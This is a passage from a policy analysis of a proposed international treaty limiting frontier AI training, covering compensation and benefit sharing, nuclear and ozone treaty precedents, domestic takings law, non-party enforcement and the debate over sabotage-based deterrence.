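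| Chips on the recipient's territory | China and states with ambitious AI industries | Shortens it at once | Only new deliveries, unless the chips have remote locks |
| Chip-making equipment | China | Shortens it for many years | Hardly, apart from spare parts and servicing |
| Share in a joint project | China and middle powers | Depends on what their researchers learn | Access, but not knowledge |

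### Why the best payments are the most dangerous

China would need 12.4 million H100s to match the American stock. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, they would cost around $390 billion, a little over half of what the four American companies planned to spend this year. But the chips would cut the time China needs for a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's from ten months to six weeks, so the security risk is a bigger obstacle than the price.

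O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit sharing could let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. Nuclear suppliers learned this in 1974, when India tested an explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States the heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes.

Remote access avoids this problem but creates the opposite one, because the provider can cut it off in an afternoon. That makes it less valuable as compensation, especially after June, when an American government demand led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. If China gave up its own frontier programme in exchange for access to American models, it would depend on every future American president to honour the agreement.

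Nuclear diplomats tried to solve a similar problem by offering fuel instead of the plants that make it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a bank of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The bank received $150 million in pledges from donors and its first fuel in 2019. A country can buy from it if its ordinary supply fails, so it has less need to build an enrichment plant that could also make material for bombs. Several developing countries feared that suppliers would use the bank as a reason to deny them enrichment technology. A reserve of computing power in a neutral country could work the same way for AI, but would probably meet the same objection.

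Providing benefits in instalments would give the recipient a reason to stay. Suppose a country could gain 30 by leaving and the other parties offer benefits worth 100. If it receives everything on signing, it has no further benefits to lose by leaving. If it receives 10 a year for ten years, it would forfeit at least 30 by leaving at any time in the first seven years. After that, the remaining benefits would soon be worth less than the gain from leaving, so the parties would need to extend them before then. Supervised computing suits this arrangement because the recipient uses it a day at a time.

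### What the AI proposals offer

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would reward good regulation with access to chips. An international AI agency would set safeguards for frontier training and check whether countries followed them. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency found compliant, and a country that lost access could regain it by correcting the problem. The agency would also promote research and the sharing of benefits.

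Belfield argues that this reward would remain effective because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a country cut off from them falls behind within a few years or even months. This would be much less true under MIRI's draft, which restricts research on better chips. If designs stopped improving, a country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty, and its chips would remain competitive until they wore out.

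Belfield acknowledges that critics could call his agreement arrogant and unfair, since it would allow some countries to have a dangerous capability and deny it to others. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent new conditions on their purchases. China might see the agreement as hostile, although Belfield points out that it would at least offer a way out of the export controls. However, permission to buy chips is of little use to a poor country that cannot afford them.

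O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, addresses that weakness by combining safety regulation, benefit sharing and controls on exports to non-members. The states that gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially in the Global South. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, reserved inference capacity, support for their own AI industries, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the package from the start, because earlier programmes disappointed many of them and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

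His plan is mainly for the United States and its democratic allies. It leaves open whether China could join and who would fund the budget, which he expects to be large.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has studied benefit sharing more generally. Its *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, widening access to AI systems, and transferring part of the financial proceeds. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Dennis and colleagues also suggest that leading countries may share AI because they want a bigger global market. This makes the offer cheaper for the leader, but a recipient might reasonably question whether it is being compensated or just treated as a new customer. Scholefield and colleagues consider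 benefit sharing and trade more promising incentives than a joint research project.

In MIRI's draft, the reward for joining is the right to make, own and use AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues call this a "positive incentive" and compare it to the way countries without nuclear weapons may keep nuclear plants if they admit inspectors. This right would mostly let the United States and China keep what they already have. A state with no chips would gain less, because even non-members could rent supervised computing from members unless the parties tightened the rules. The members of the Executive Council would pay for the treaty's regular budget, but the draft sets up no fund for other states.

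None of these proposals sets a price for the American lead or for China's lost chance to catch up. Any price would depend on whether the winner could control superintelligence, which Amodei and MIRI disagree about. Two governments with the same disagreement could not agree on a sum even if they had identical data on chips and models.

### The bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offered vague compensation to the states that gave up more. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Under Article VI, all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, undertook to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty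 set no budget for the technology and no date for disarmament.

Members did receive some technology. In the early 2020s the IAEA's technical cooperation fund had a target of about €90 million a year, or roughly €600,000 for each of the around 150 countries and territories it supported. The support was mostly in fields such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. The agency spent more, around €150 million a year, on inspections and other verification. Only about two dozen of the more than 180 members without nuclear weapons operate nuclear power stations, though cost explains much of this.

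After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten restrictions on exports of sensitive equipment. Many developing countries complained that these restrictions broke the promise in Article IV. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction on trade. India had built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, yet it now received much the same reward as countries that had renounced weapons.

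Disarmament took longer to begin. The five nuclear powers had about 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect, and the number kept rising until 1986, when it exceeded 70,000. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that they had about 11,750 by January 2025. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow, so it is weak evidence that the NPT's promise worked. All five are modernising their arsenals, and China's is growing.

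In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, largely out of frustration with this record. No nuclear-armed country has joined it.

Yet very few members have left the NPT, and Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been. Most members had no serious weapons programme to give up and benefited when their neighbours also renounced the bomb. Many also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Modest payments may similarly be enough for states that could never have trained a frontier model. China would give up much more and would have reason to distrust a promise to relax export controls at an unspecified time.

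### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol was much more specific. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay their obligations by ten years. Under later amendments, rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

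China and India would not join without money as well as extra time to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund can pay, for example, for the new machinery a refrigerator factory needs to use a different coolant. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Rich countries have contributed about $5 billion to the fund since 1991, and the parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and decisions put to a vote need a majority of each group. Recipients therefore have far more control than they would under MIRI's draft, in which only Executive Council members vote.

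The results are among the best of any environmental treaty. Every country has joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol originally targeted. According to a 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The fund contributed to these results, as did the substitutes that chemical companies developed and the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out.

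An AI fund could copy the equal voting and the practice of paying for specific costs. It could pay for inspectors' equipment, the transfer of chips to monitored sites, or a hospital's access to an existing model. But China's lost chance to lead in AI has no specific cost that the fund could reimburse.

AI payments would also be easier to misuse. The fund's $965 million would buy about 31,000 H100s at the 2025 price, not counting buildings or electricity. In a supervised data centre, those chips could run a model the size of Llama 3.1 and produce around 170 million 1,000-token answers a day. But a government that decided to cheat could use them to reach MIRI's training ceiling in nine hours and complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

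### Why later deadlines suit ozone better

Giving developing countries a later deadline did little harm to the ozone layer because the damage depends on total emissions. Suppose developing countries use 15 units of CFCs a year and everyone else uses 85. If developing countries continue at that rate for ten extra years, they add 150 units, or one and a half years of the world's earlier use. Everyone else still stops using 85 units a year on schedule, so most of the benefit is not delayed.

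The danger from superintelligence depends on the most advanced project anywhere, so if 99 out of 100 developers stop and the last one builds a system that nobody can control, the others will not have prevented the harm. Emissions, by contrast, fall by 99 per cent if 99 out of 100 equal polluters stop.

The Montreal Protocol has some room for error, as a late violation showed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The violation took years to discover and stop, but it probably delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. A treaty restricting AI may have less room for error, because a secret project to build superintelligence might need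 to succeed only once in that time.

A long exemption would also benefit the wrong country, because China is the only follower close enough to the leader to use it. Ten years would let China go far beyond the point at which the leader had stopped. States without frontier developers could safely have longer to pay their contributions or set up a national regulator, because neither delay would let them train a larger model.

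### Compensation inside countries

A government that signs the treaty would also face claims for compensation at home. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use its power to take property to move chips into monitored facilities, and pay the owners. They acknowledge that the agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets, but don't estimate the cost.

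The compensation the U.S. Constitution would require depends on what the government does to the property. If it seized or destroyed chips, it would normally owe their market value. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this rule covers movable goods as well as land. At the 2025 price of an H100, the American stock of chips would be worth up to $450 billion, though older chips would sell for less.

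Companies would have a weaker claim to compensation if they could still sell inference under a training ban. Courts usually judge such restrictions by their economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused compensation to gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment. The owners had kept their mines and lost only the right to operate them. A court might treat a training ban the same way, especially if the government presented it as an emergency measure.

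In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but it distinguished this from ordinary safety inspections and access required by a licence. Trade secrets can also count as property, so a developer might have a claim to compensation if the government passed the developer's confidential training methods to foreign inspectors.

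The legal minimum could therefore be far below what companies would lose. Just compensation normally excludes lost future profits, which are a large part of what investors in AI companies are paying for. The four companies' $725 billion investment for 2026 also includes buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers that would remain useful, and their AI chips could still earn money from inference. But if a treaty reduced the value of that one year's investment by a tenth, the loss would be about $73 billion. Companies facing losses that large would probably lobby the Senate against the treaty unless Congress offered more than the courts would award.

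Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations shows how such a dispute might end. The government extended the stations' operating lives in 2010, then reversed its decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The Constitutional Court upheld the closure but required compensation for some of the losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. As part of the settlement, one of them, the Swedish company Vattenfall, dropped a claim for several billion euros that it had brought before an international tribunal under an investment treaty. American companies could bring similar claims against countries that host their data centres, so an AI treaty would need to specify whether governments that enforce it are liable to foreign investors.

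## Why would other states join, and what if they refuse?

The United States and China could not keep a limit on frontier training for long on their own. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. Other states would therefore have to accept limits too, or at least stop supplying anyone who refused to.

### What most countries would gain and lose

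For most countries, the main gain is protection from a race they can't influence. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and damage of 200, the loser expected a payoff of −80 because it shared the damage but not the prize. A country without frontier developers is in that position whoever wins, and it can't improve its chances by building first. A treaty that worked would bring the country's payoff back to zero and let it keep using existing models.

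But the illustration leaves out what such a country gains from using models built elsewhere. Open-weight models currently give it most of the abilities of frontier models within months, for little money. A ceiling far below today's training runs would largely stop those models from improving, and a government that doubts the danger would see this as a pure loss.

It would also lose the option of developing its own models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023, with 180 billion weights and 3.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times MIRI's ceiling. Swiss universities released Apertus in 2025 as a public alternative to commercial models. Its larger version, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller version, with 8 billion weights,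 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That would have been legal, but an American and a Chinese inspector would both have had to come to the Swiss site and approve the run in writing.

Other members would also have less say than the two founders in making the rules. Under Article XIV of the draft, they can recommend amendments, but the Executive Council can reject them. An amendment takes effect once the Council agrees, so the United States and China could rewrite the treaty without anyone else's consent. An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that ratify it.

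In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. He was praising a new Chinese-led organisation, but his objection applies even more strongly to a council of two. Scher and colleagues defend the Council's small size by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies. They expect strong states, such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council, to join only if the terms suit their interests.

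Small countries may also hesitate because of the cost of monitoring. In a separate article on non-parties, the MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that monitoring is expensive relative to a small economy, especially early on, when few members share the work and many countries remain outside. The team suggests that the founders do most of the early monitoring and that richer members help poorer ones.

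### States that could block a treaty

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have more to bargain with, because the leaders cannot build many advanced chips without them. Germany does too, since the optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. These countries would also lose more than most, because a cap on chip production would cut sales at some of their most valuable companies. They could reasonably ask for compensation or a seat on the Council, which Scher and colleagues suggest might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development".

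The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have less leverage than their monopolies suggest. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld a licence for ASML to send an EUV machine to China. ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, which gives the American government a legal means of restricting sales of the machines. South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection.

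China can also apply pressure. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November.

A state in the chip supply chain could perhaps resist one of the two powers with the other's help. If both powers wanted a treaty, refusing would be much harder, and the state would probably use its position to get better terms. If neither power wanted one, an embargo could stop them from getting new chips, but they could keep using the chips they already had.

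### A treaty led by middle powers

Some researchers think middle powers, meaning countries with substantial wealth or influence but no frontier developers, should start without the two leaders. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, proposes a coalition that would try to deter everyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. The paper argues that no middle power can win the race or stop a superpower on its own. The coalition could restrict trade with countries that kept trying to build superintelligence, and each new member would add pressure until the superpowers preferred to join.

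*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, offers a more gradual route. In a framework convention, states agree on general aims first and add detailed protocols later, as they did for the ozone layer. CIGI's proposed safety protocol would leave low-risk AI alone and license riskier systems under common standards. Only an international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop those that pose an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. Governments could begin without agreeing on a FLOP threshold.

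The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is an encouraging precedent for middle powers. Canada led the negotiations, 122 governments signed that December, and the trade in mines almost disappeared, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which was not bound by the ban.

A landmine ban also saves lives in every country that obeys it, even if others stay out, whereas a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China omits the two countries most likely to build it. Amadori et al.'s proposal therefore depends on whether trade pressure could change the policy of two governments that regard AI as vital to their security. Past pressure on the Netherlands gives some reason for doubt, though a large coalition would be harder to intimidate than one country.

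### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has already formed a large group of states around AI, for a different purpose. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, had signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

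By 12 August, China counted 38 founders. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, as the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik points out in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Seven of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not.

The Ministry says the organisation aims for international cooperation and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Sytnik reports that Beijing has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 of them a weather-warning system.

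None of these aims or functions would limit the training of models. According to Sytnik, the agreement covers only civilian AI, creates no permanent independent scientific body and leaves members to settle disputes by consultation. Its support for open-source AI would, if anything, help more countries build on advanced models.

The voting rules are much more equal than MIRI's. Each member has one vote on the organisation's council. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the council first seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum, so with 38 members, a meeting would need at least 26, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. China could be outvoted, which could never happen to it on MIRI's Council. China will still have other influence, since the headquarters are in Shanghai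 and the agreement doesn't cap how much of the budget one donor may provide.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia accepted it through a government decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). In early December it was unclear whether the agreement was in force.

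The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on secure AI supply chains and has about two dozen members, including Japan, South Korea and Britain. The State Department has drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they can't belong to both groups, according to IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides as Washington Threatens To Expel*. In September, Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, was still considering a Chinese invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*.

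Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese initiatives. At the Shanghai conference, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. For most countries, accepting MIRI's ceiling would mean remaining only a consumer. The two initiatives could still make a treaty easier to spread, because the United States and China each already have partners they could bring in. But Washington would first have to stop asking countries to choose between the two.

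### How the treaty would treat non-parties

Article I of MIRI's draft allows only members to own or operate AI chips and factories that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Besides the embargo on chips and chip-making equipment, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes banning imports of non-parties' AI services, limiting raw materials for their AI industries and, if necessary, imposing wider sanctions and visa bans. These penalties are partly meant to protect companies in member countries from rivals that don't pay for safety and monitoring.

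The draft's ban on supporting prohibited research would also apply to citizens of member states, wherever they are. The team worries that even a few experts who moved to a country outside the treaty could greatly help that country's AI programme, so it wants researchers to know they risk arrest if they continue prohibited work abroad.

The draft is less clear about cloud computing. A company in a non-member country might rent chips in a member country, where inspectors could check that it wasn't training a forbidden model. But Article I reserves supervised AI activities for members, which could be read as a ban on such rentals. Denying cloud access would put more pressure on a country to join, but it would also cut off hospitals and businesses that only run existing models.

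The embargo would work best against countries with few chips, so the MIRI team considers it vital that every country with a large stock joins. The team expects the chips in countries that don't join to wear out gradually.

Better algorithms could more than offset a non-party's chip failures. Suppose a fifth of its remaining chips fail each year and it obtains no new ones, while training efficiency triples each year. Its effective capacity would still grow 2.4-fold a year (0.8 × 3). If restrictions on research held the efficiency gain to 1.3-fold a year, its capacity would stay almost level. The chip embargo therefore depends heavily on controlling research, including in countries that never agreed to the controls.

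### Sabotage and military strikes

If trade pressure fails, Article XII allows "Protective Actions". A member could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize chip clusters, or destroy AI hardware by military force. It would need credible evidence that a state or other actor was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or was about to. The target could be a member or a non-party.

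The draft requires these actions to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, they must follow milder steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must minimise harm to civilians, may not seek territory or regime change, and must publicly state what it is targeting and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action only after it has begun.

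These powers are much broader than they first appear because, under a definition in Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. A non-party that trained a model the size of Switzerland's larger Apertus model would meet that description, even though Apertus is plainly not superintelligent. The proportionality requirement should prevent a strike over such a small training run, but each attacker would initially judge for itself whether a strike was proportionate.

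The legal basis for using force against a state that refuses to join is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept defence against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined it. The Security Council could authorise force, but Russia, Britain and France could each veto that, as could the treaty's two founders.

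Members could also attack the wrong target. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because of a soil sample said to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The United States never publicly proved that the factory had made chemical weapons. Data centres would be even easier to misjudge, because the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work.

When violations are rare, false accusations can outnumber correct ones. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 1,000 suspicious sites, of which ten hide forbidden projects. If the agencies identify 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the rest, they will flag nine forbidden projects and about 20 innocent sites. Inspections could clear most of the innocent sites, but a state outside the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors, and a government that refused them might only be protecting military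 secrets.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states already can. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the attempt because they fear both that state's dominance and a loss of control over the AI. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

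Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of responses. A rival could begin with espionage, move on to covert sabotage of the training process, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and later bomb the data centres. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommend that states explain this ladder to each other and build data centres away from cities. They argue that large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt because such projects depend on many employees and on big, fragile sites.

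The comparison with nuclear deterrence has prompted much of the criticism. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, often on uncertain evidence. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that governments may be unable to observe when a rival is close to superintelligence, so they could strike too early or too late. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND also questioned the analogy and whether sabotage would work reliably. A project spread over many protected sites could survive an attack, and a state that expected one might hide its work better.

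David Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's draft, argued in 2025 that MAIM needed clearer red lines and that states had to draw them earlier. The draft does both by setting a training ceiling far below the level expected to be dangerous and having inspectors check compliance. It also lets states use the threat against much smaller violations, though they would be less willing to risk a war over these.

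### Could enforcement be equal?

The treaty gives every member the same right to take Protective Actions. If Togo had credible evidence of a secret American project, it could lawfully attack the data centre, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate. But only a few states could carry out such an attack, and even fewer would be willing to risk it.

The Executive Council couldn't correct this imbalance. It could call for sanctions or order a violator to give up hardware, but either founder could veto a finding against itself. A founder that wrongly attacked a small country could also block the Council from condemning the attack.

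The target's strength affects whether a state would gain by striking. Suppose a state believes that a foreign project has a probability r of causing a disaster that would do it 1,000 units of harm, and that a strike has an even chance of stopping the project. The strike would then prevent an expected 500r units of harm. If a small country's retaliation would do 10 units of harm, the state gains by striking when r is above 2 per cent. If a strike on a nuclear power has a one-in-five chance of starting a war that does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 200, and r must be above 40 per cent. At the 10 per cent risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, the state would attack the small country but not the nuclear power.

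The two founders would still have other ways to restrain each other. China could withhold rare earths, and the United States could withhold chips and chip-making tools. Either could covertly sabotage the other's project or threaten to resume its own training. But resuming training would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop, so while it would protect that founder against falling behind, everyone would still be exposed to the danger of superintelligence.

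Nuclear-armed states with few AI chips, such as Russia, fall between these cases. Other countries would be very unlikely to bomb a Russian data centre, but they could prevent Russia from buying enough chips to fill a large one. An embargo would therefore affect states more equally than the threat of a strike, though it too would hurt the United States far less than Russia.

### Would shared danger persuade powers to accept enforcement?

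MIRI argues that governments would want enforcement once they understood the danger. Superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so stopping a country's project would protect that country too. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who see this to support limited strikes as a last resort. They put the threat of strikes in the treaty text because they think clear consequences deter better than unstated ones and written rules make abuse harder.

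MIRI also compares such cooperation to wartime coalitions of rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought together against Nazi Germany despite deep hostility between them. The alliance shows that a common danger can outweigh distrust. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither needed convincing that the danger was real. None of the allies let another's forces attack its territory, and Soviet spies stole American nuclear secrets while the alliance lasted.

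The argument from shared danger is also least persuasive to the governments most likely to violate the treaty. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would have little reason to build it. The likely violator is one that thinks it can control the technology, and it would see a strike on its data centres as an attack on its security, even if it had signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues recognise that the threat of a strike must deter such governments too. It might deter them by making their projects unlikely to succeed, but states that carried out a strike could not count on the target not to retaliate.

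Even a successful strike could make the problem worse. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear weapons programme and made it harder to find. A country that lost a data centre might respond the same way, and one with nuclear weapons could also retaliate. The treaty's members would promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, but that promise would do little to restrain a country that believed the attack was meant to preserve a rival's lead.
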